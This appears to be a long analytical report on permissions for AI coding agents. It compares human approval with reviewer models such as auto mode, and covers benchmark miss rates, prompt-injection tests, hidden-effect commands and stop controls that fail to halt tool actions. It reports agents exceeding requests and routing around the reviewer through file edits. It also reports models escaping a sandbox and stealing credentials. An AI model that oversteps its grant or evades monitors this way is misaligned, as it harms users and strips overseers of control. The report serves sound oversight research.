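Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling, provided the monitor checks every protected action and never underestimates an action's effects. They have not measured how often agents change in ways that matter, or how often their system would interrupt useful work. The ceiling, B, is also hard to set, because a high one offers little protection and a low one keeps stopping the agent.

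### Tasks that outlast their access

The most obvious objection to expiry is that it interrupts long tasks. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to reorganise several thousand records overnight, and its access ends at two in the morning. She may arrive to find only half the records reorganised, which could be worse than if the assistant had never started. If it has to ask her to renew its access instead, she gets more prompts.

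Better renewal can prevent some of this. The authorisation server can keep issuing short tokens while the task is running, up to a final deadline set in the grant. The software can also warn the agent when that deadline is near, so it can stop at a safe point. But someone still has to estimate how long the task will take.

Another proposal is to allow standing access only for routine, reversible work and let all other access expire. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between drafting an email and sending it, which suggests a way to separate the two kinds of access. The assistant could keep permission to edit a drafts folder with a version history, but lose permission to send mail outside the company after each report. For the overnight job, it could reorganise copies of the records and wait until morning for permission to replace the originals.

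Withholding standing access for the actions that are hardest to undo would still give users some of its convenience elsewhere. The standing permissions that remained would still need an owner and regular reviews, and could lapse after a period without use.

Read access is harder to classify because reading a file changes nothing, but nobody can undo a disclosure. The harm to Vercel's customers came from an attacker reading their settings. An assistant that uses a client's records to write a report should therefore lose access when the report is finished, even if it will need the same records next month.

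## The case for broad and lasting access

If the assistant loses its access after every report for Alice, the employee has to grant it again the next month. Supporters of broad and lasting access would let the employee grant access once, and to more of her information. With last year's reports, her calendar and her correspondence with Alice, the assistant could work out that Alice wants two pages and will be away on Friday.

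### What more access makes possible

Even critics of today's agents accept that access makes them more useful. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that the more data and context an agent has, the better it can act for its user. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that agents can only observe until they are also allowed to do things such as send an email or schedule a meeting.

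Interruptions also make long tasks impractical. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If it had stopped for approval at 10:15, it would have waited all night. The engineer also runs three or four sessions at once, which would be hard if each kept prompting him. But this is an argument for fewer prompts rather than wider access, and Nuro's engineers still block the most dangerous commands in their settings.

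The third argument is an analogy with employees, who hold standing access, as a bookkeeper does to the ledger. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that developers should aim for a future in which agents like Codex can be trusted with the same permissions as employees, but added, "We do not live in that future today". They want agents to have common sense and to resist manipulation. A footnote suggests that the future they describe could begin as soon as late 2026. In July, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandboxed test, stolen credentials and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

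The comparison with employees has another weakness. An employer can discipline or sue an employee who misuses her access, but an agent has no legal personhood and no assets to pay for the damage. Employees' standing access is also usually limited to their role, so the comparison supports lasting access better than it supports broad access.

A more capable agent also doesn't necessarily need more freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that greater capability doesn't inevitably bring more. A better model might even need less access, if it can write Alice's report from the approved records alone.

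### What users do

Many users of coding agents already choose broad permissions. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code, which describe the situation in June 2026, before auto mode became the default:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
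| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks off | 25% |

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users, which would mean almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about a quarter of active users had a very broad rule.

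The 62% figure is also hard to interpret, because it combines people who turned off every check with people who chose not to be asked again about one harmless command. Similarly, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let Codex run any `python` command outside the sandbox, but it gave no percentage.

Users also seem to loosen their settings with experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of that increase may come from cautious people quitting before they reached 750 sessions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them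 have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck's stories limit what the agent can do without their approval. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks every call by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers, but their distinction between work they can inspect later and actions that immediately affect other people is useful.

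### The claimed gains

Anthropic and OpenAI make three claims about how much users gain when a reviewer model replaces approval prompts:

| Claimed gain | Basis | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% more pull requests | Auto mode users among Anthropic's Teams and Enterprise customers | Whether auto mode caused the difference |
| 9 times longer between interruptions | All Claude Code use, compared with the previous default | Whether users finished more work |
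| About 200 times fewer stops for approval | An internal OpenAI snapshot of Auto-review, compared with manual approval | Whether the actions were useful or safe |

The last two mostly describe how the products work. Replacing a person with a model will reduce how often the software stops for a person. In OpenAI's snapshot, the ratio was 720 stops to three. A user who turned off all checks would never be asked for approval, whatever the agent did.

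The 25% figure measures output, which matters more, but it is observational. Anthropic does not explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between users. The gap could exist even if auto mode had no effect, for example if the people who adopted it were already submitting 20 pull requests a month and everyone else 16.

Such differences can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Even before adopting AI tools, early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer with her own earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Output rose by about 12% when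 a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

In a study at Microsoft, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) compared engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI with engineers who never did. They used the non-adopters' output to predict what adopters would have produced without the tools. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date three months earlier, the effect was close to zero, as it should be. They caution that engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

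That 24% is the estimated gain from using a command-line agent at all, among engineers who already had AI in their code editors. If auto mode alone caused Anthropic's 25%, changing who approves an agent's actions would increase output about as much as introducing the agent did. This is possible, since the companies and users differ, but self-selection probably accounts for part of Anthropic's figure. A company could measure the effect of auto mode itself by giving it to some teams at random.

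None of these figures compares broad access with narrow access. An agent in auto mode may have access to the same files and credentials as one that asks before every command. The benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues comes closer, since it measured how much less often agents succeeded under strict limits.

### Friction at setup

An agent company gains when new customers can start work within minutes, because they may give up at any setting they have to choose first. Customers also gain, because they can grant all the access with one click. They and their employers bear the risk if the agent misuses that access.

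There is good evidence that people avoid configuring permissions. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories, about 0.5%, declared any limits on permissions. The detection tool was fragile and may have missed some. By comparison, 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, which automates software builds, declared permissions, so developers will write limits in some settings. The study also found that 58% of the agent files had never changed after their first version, which suggests that many initial settings last.

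This evidence doesn't show how many customers a company would lose by requiring setup. An agent can also be easy to set up without having broad access. Codex, for example, comes with a ready-made sandbox. But Trębacz and colleagues write that when the sandbox blocks something mundane, frustrated users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer restricts the agent.

### Data and connections that make switching costly

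After a year, the employee's assistant may have learned Alice's preferences, kept notes on every report and connected to six of the company's services. A rival assistant would start with none of this. Moure and colleagues call the process behind this advantage a "context flywheel", in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more users, and those users bring more data.

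The employee gets better reports from this. Her supplier gains a customer whom competitors will struggle to win over, and she bears the risk that the supplier later raises prices or lets quality slip. Moure and colleagues support this mostly with argument and examples, not with measurements of how many customers stay because of their data. One example is that, as of August 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even if she consented. They also describe a counterexample, the code editor Cursor, which grew from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months, against incumbents with more user data.

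An assistant's connections are easier to replace than its memory. Many services now support the Model Context Protocol, so the employee could authorise a rival assistant to use the same file service, but may have no similar way to transfer what the first assistant learned from those files.

Moure and colleagues want to open access to any agent the user chooses, not reduce it. They want that access to be tightly scoped and temporary, and they want users to be able to take an agent's memory elsewhere. Expiring access alone would not prevent lock-in, since an assistant could lose access to the client's records after each report and still keep everything it had learned from them.

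### Immediate gains and rare harm

Users notice the time they save at once, while a serious mistake may never happen to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad access saves an employee ten minutes every working day but has a 1 in 2,000 chance each day of causing damage that takes 400 hours to repair. Over 2,000 days, she would expect to save about 333 hours and lose 400, so the access is a bad bargain. Yet the chance of getting through a year of 220 working days without an incident is

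(1 − 1/2,000)²²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Nine in ten employees would therefore see only the benefit that year, and could reasonably tell colleagues that broad access had caused them no trouble. The developer benefits immediately from those recommendations, and from extra usage if it charges by use. The employee and her employer bear the eventual loss.

How rare serious harm is remains unclear. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow it to use their data. Under manual approval, 6.3% of these sessions contained production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The share was lower under auto mode, and is presumably lower in ordinary sessions. But a model graded the sessions, and the sample was unusual, so these figures cannot be used as the daily risk in the calculation.

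The growth in automatic approval fits this account, since people may reasonably become more trusting after hundreds of uneventful sessions. But automatic approval would also grow if people had simply tired of the prompts.

### Costs that fall on other people

The person who grants broad access often bears only part of the risk. After the breach at Vercel, customers had to replace their credentials, though they had no part in the employee's decision to connect the tool.

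Colleagues can end up with more work even when nothing goes wrong. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the work than people did. The rates at which developers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat, so quality did not fall by those measures. These were effects of AI coding in general, not of broad permissions. But if auto mode does increase output by 25%, the extra pull requests will also need review.

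Services on the other side of a transaction also take on risk. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a bank can't distinguish an agent using its user's credentials from the user herself. The bank therefore cannot refuse a request that exceeds what she delegated, and investigators may have no record of who was responsible.

### The privacy objection

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* responds to OpenAI's launch of an agent that could search a user's email and calendar. The campaign group argues that because these tools are more useful when they have more data, companies will be tempted to weaken the controls that limit their access to it. OpenAI had told users they were "always in control", but Privacy International objects that the company left them to weigh the risks themselves, and that it used data for training by default outside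 enterprise, team and student accounts. The group also asks what happens to data about a user's family or employer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent can infer private facts by combining sources. A calendar, a bank statement and an inbox might together reveal an illness, money trouble or immigration status that the user never disclosed. They also warn about conflicts of interest. Amazon's shopping agent can draw on a customer's full purchase history, and Amazon does not tell customers how it weighs its own products against alternatives. This gives Amazon an incentive to steer customers, but it is not evidence that Amazon has done so.

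Disclosure would only partly solve this, they argue, because a user cannot see the options an agent rejected. They propose a legal duty on companies to act in the user's interests and a rule limiting data to what each instruction requires. They would require explicit consent only for certain high-stakes actions, since approving everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They also cite smartphones, where it took years, several scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission before Apple and Google gave users direct control over the data apps could take.

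### How informed the choice is

Supporters of broad access can reply that users choose it. Half of Claude Code's active command-line users have voluntarily written an allow rule, and a person may sensibly accept some loss of privacy to save time. This argument holds only to the extent that users understand what they are accepting.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of all 115 respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Of the 107, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of subagents that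 "you can't really perceive" what they are doing.

People in this sample were better placed than most to understand the risks. They reported their own habits, so the figures probably make those habits look better than they are. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners generally.

Most respondents said they would limit an agent's access. When asked what they would never grant, 61.7% named sensitive data, 58.9% named email or other personal information, and 56.1% named administrator access. 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81.3% if its scope was clearly limited. Some may still have given an agent more access than they intended, because an agent that can read a whole home folder may find passwords and personal files there.

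The people who set standing rules in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask", so they too avoided granting broad permission in advance. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request. Only 15 of them ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted. By approving actions one at a time, participants gave the agent much of the freedom they had declined to grant in advance.

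The figures on allow rules are therefore stronger evidence that users want fewer interruptions than that they want agents to have lasting access to everything. Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A user who does understand the exchange can accept it for her own calendar and email, but not on behalf of Alice, whose messages are in the same inbox.

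## Whether people or models catch more dangerous actions

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in an August post that they approved 97%. The company argued in August that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

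### What an approval rate can show

How much an approval rate reveals depends on how common dangerous actions are. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate (the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through) and f the false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions a reviewer blocks). Then

approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d·m

A user's approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions she catches. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a user who approves 97% of prompts might be refusing every dangerous action and 2.5% of the harmless ones, or approving every dangerous action and refusing 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because she would have done the job another way. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue either, since models don't get tired of prompts and the reviewer model in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot approved 99% of the requests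 it saw.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, because users choose the rejection option, labelled "No, keep planning", to ask for changes.

Some people approve a harmful command because the prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

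Developers' own accounts are better evidence that people skim approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven kinds of agent action. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

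Developers who were careful with code were not much more careful with actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to skim than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to skim four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

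The respondents described their own habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and hurried answers. The survey also doesn't show how many dangerous actions these people let through, which would require testing them with dangerous actions.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested human reviewers through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

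The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

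The testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Comparing them is a good way to measure fatigue if the vendor placed the commands at random, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

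The biggest weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no code to lose and may have assumed that nothing in the environment mattered. A user at work might recognise an important folder or server that a tester would not. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

The experiment also measured attention to obvious danger, where a model with a long list of rules about what to block should do well. Anthropic's post does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they matched those rules. The post also does not give a false alarm rate for the testers or the model, which matters because a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

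Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to justify a change to its own product. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agreed on his blog the next day that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

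The gap is probably too wide for these weaknesses to reverse it. If users at work caught obvious dangers four times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%. But the comparison is with a typical user, and some people read every prompt. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action.

### Harm in real sessions

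Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The grading model scored severity from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and the manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level Anthropic tested.

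These percentages depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had the same number of sessions and 63 harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more auto mode sessions if a blocked command made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it examined or what triggers a flag.

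Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic does not say whether the manual sessions included actions that a saved allow rule let through without human review. The result agrees with the tester experiment but adds only weak evidence.

### The developers' own error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their reviewers on sets of dangerous actions. OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions caught, so the miss rate here is 100% minus recall.

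| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | Real overreach | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic overreach | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% |

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

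Anthropic could have missed fewer real cases by accepting more interruptions. Auto mode's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, but it blocked about 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees (8.5%). Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to about 40 (0.4%) but raised the miss rate to 17%.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate adds up over a session. With 26 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

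1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto have included a refusal since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. False alarms alone could account for that figure if Gusto's sessions were long enough and its false alarm rate matched Anthropic's.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 0.9% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. This is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a false alarm rate, but a few of the refusals may have been correct if users sometimes approved requests without reading them.

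The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers only attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, Auto-review missed 9.8%, although they say most of the additional misses were not serious. None of these numbers shows which company has the better reviewer, because each company wrote its own tests.

Apollo Research's work for Anthropic provides a partial outside check. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, shared the successful ones with Anthropic, and retested auto mode after Anthropic had strengthened it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but these included attacks Anthropic had seen and could prepare for. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those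 it had previously caught, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned both Apollo's work and Trajectory Labs' separate comparison with Codex.

### The 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April and found a far higher miss rate. The test used requests with clear goals but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts across four routine tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting files left over from software builds.

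Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes prompts that vary in how precisely they identify their target, whether the action could affect one object or many, and whether it takes place in a low-risk development environment or an important shared one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and people checked its verdicts.

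The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The rates that Ji and colleagues report imply this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 actions the reviewer checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
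| 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode did not send the 93 edits to the reviewer because it allows changes to files inside the project. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often changed the same records by editing a file. This happened most in the build-file cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. The test may overstate how often an edit can do such damage, because a company's record of running jobs is usually on a server rather than in a project folder.

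Edits that the reviewer skipped account for less than half of the unauthorised actions it missed. Among the actions it did check, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block on these prompts was almost no indication of whether the user had authorised the action.

The reviewer seems to have responded to how alarming an action looked. According to Machine Heart, false alarms rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The miss rate fell from 94.4% for actions on a single object, such as deleting one wrong branch, to 77.6% for the most sweeping actions.

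### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate is an average over whichever cases the testers chose. Suppose auto mode missed 10% of plain overreach and 80% of ambiguous overreach. A collection with one ambiguous case in ten would then give

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

whereas a collection of only ambiguous cases would give 80%. These component rates are invented, but the two real collections do differ in this way. Anthropic's cases had all struck someone as wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they attribute the higher figure to this difference in workload, not to an error by Anthropic.

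The miss rate a particular user should expect depends on her habits, so neither figure gives it. Someone who often writes requests like "clean up the old branches" will be closer to the AmPermBench conditions than someone who names each branch.

Ambiguous requests are also where people should have the advantage, because the user knows which branches she meant. No study described here has tested whether users apply that knowledge in their own work. Participants in Yan's experiment approved 133 actions that went beyond the request, so knowing what was asked for is not enough by itself. But they were supervising a simulated agent and had little reason to care which files it touched.

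### What has changed since April

Since Ji and colleagues tested auto mode, Anthropic has given it a newer reviewer model and more information about the repository. Several rules in Anthropic's current documentation cover the mistakes that occurred in AmPermBench. By default, the reviewer should block changes on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. It should also block the deletion of most stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

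These rules should help the reviewer block more actions like the 64 unauthorised ones it checked and allowed. They would do little about edits like the 51 it never checked, because edits in the working folder still skip review unless they touch certain protected paths. Running AmPermBench again on the current version would show how much the changes have helped.

### Commands that hide their effects

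Some commands look the same whether they are safe or not. A user might ask an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent might propose `make clean && make`. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines whether this command deletes only the build folder or the source code as well.

*Shall We Approve?*, from Singapore Management University, tested this in October 2026 with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers ran auto mode in a recent version of Claude Code, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their results don't measure how the product performs with the reviewer Anthropic supplies.

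Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval. Some of that difference may come from the agent software, since the auto mode runs used Claude Code and the runs without approval did not. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm rates were 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

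A stronger reviewer model might do better on SABER, but it would have the same difficulty with the twins. Auto mode withholds tool results from its reviewer, so the reviewer would not see the code inside the tool even if the agent had read it. A person looking at an ordinary approval prompt would not see that code either.

The same researchers built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records what happens, and gives a reviewer model a short report of the effects. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-effect tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

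Caper's own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. The information a reviewer sees may therefore matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a model, and software could show the same report to a person.

Caper cannot undo effects outside its sandbox, such as a sent email, so it must block network access during the trial run. The researchers built the hidden-effect benchmark themselves and ran each task only once. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in a small number of test runs in August 2026.

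### A trial on users' own work

The evidence suggests that the reviewer model catches obvious dangers better than a typical user does. The model did badly in an independent test on ambiguous requests, but nobody has run an equivalent test on people. Salerno and colleagues wrote in October that no study had looked at how developers decide on individual permission requests as they come up during development.

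An independent trial could fill this gap by recruiting developers who agree to have their sessions studied. Researchers would randomly assign each session to approval prompts, a reviewer model, or a reviewer model that passes doubtful cases to the user. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's flagged sessions.

A trial that counted only real accidents would have to be very large. If serious harm occurred in 1 in 1,000 sessions under one method and 1 in 2,000 under another, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that used planted commands would need only about 170 in each group to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 65% one. As in Anthropic's experiment, the commands would appear in the prompt but never run.

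Some of the planted commands should be dangerous only because they conflict with what the developer intended, such as deleting a branch she still needs. The researchers would have to prepare these with her help, well before the session, so that she doesn't expect them. They should also record how often each method blocks harmless actions, and ask developers afterwards which of the agent's real actions they would have refused.

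Developers who had agreed to have commands planted would probably watch more closely at first, so the trial should last long enough for that to wear off. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code, as Trębacz and colleagues note, so researchers could run it and log its decisions without waiting for a company to release its data.

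## Whether revoking a permission stops the agent

When a reviewer has let a dangerous action through, the employee may still try to stop the agent by ending the program, cancelling the task or withdrawing its access. The software will usually report success in each case, but the agent's work may continue to have effects.

### Four events that look alike

| Event | What it establishes | What can still happen |
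|---|---|---|
| Process exit | One program on one machine has ended | Services and other agents carry on with work it gave them |
| Cancellation | A service has received a request to stop, and may have accepted it | The work finishes anyway |
| Revocation | The authorisation server no longer honours a particular token | Services complete jobs they have already accepted, or accept other tokens |
| Cessation | Nothing more can happen under the grant | Earlier effects remain in place |

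The employee wants cessation, but Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that she cannot infer it from the other three, even when all of them have occurred.

### Cancellation is a request

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), in the revision of 28 July, describes how a client cancels a request. If the client reaches a service over the web, it closes the connection it was awaiting a reply on, and the service must treat this as a cancellation. If the service runs as a local program, the client sends it a short message naming the request. The service should then stop work, but it may ignore the message if the request has already finished or "cannot be cancelled".

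The service should also not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late. The employee's software therefore cannot detect whether the service stopped at once or finished the job a second later.

Whether a tool stops also depends on how its author wrote it. With the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, a long-running tool has to check whether the client has cancelled, because the library does not forcibly end the tool's code. A tool that never checks will run to the end.

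*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an extension to the protocol for longer jobs. The service returns a task identifier instead of a result, and the client uses it to check progress or cancel the task. The service must store the task before returning the identifier, so the task outlives the assistant's process and the client can pick it up again after a crash. The extension has no command for listing tasks, because services often cannot determine which caller a task belongs to. If the assistant crashes without saving an identifier, the employee's software has no standard way to find the task and cancel it.

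The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers give each other tasks, also has a cancel operation. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client that cancels a task should expect no more updates about it, if the agent supports cancellation. The absence of updates is therefore poor evidence that the work has stopped. *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for Agno's A2A software, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel but does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* adds that the agent may already have finished the task.

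The revocation rules are reasonable for what they cover, since no protocol can recall an email that a service has already sent. But an acknowledgement that a permission was revoked doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

### Actions that take effect after a stop

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Khan, an independent researcher, wrote small programs that used no language model and recorded whether a tool's action took effect after the framework should have stopped it. A dash marks a combination that does not apply or that Khan did not test.

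| Framework | Cancelled tool in a separate thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Tool past its time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Took effect | Stopped | Took effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Took effect | – | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Took effect | Stopped | Took effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Took effect | Stopped | Stopped, or the framework refused to set a limit |
| CrewAI | Took effect | – | Took effect, and only then did CrewAI report the timeout |
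| LangGraph.js | – | Took effect | Took effect |

In Python, a framework can interrupt an asynchronous tool at the points where its code waits for something, but it cannot interrupt a tool running in a separate thread this way. Two tools that look identical to the employee can therefore respond differently when she presses Stop.

Khan found a similar difference in Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs running through crashes. A job that regularly reported to Temporal received the cancellation and took no action. Without those reports, the same job acted even after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents that this can happen.

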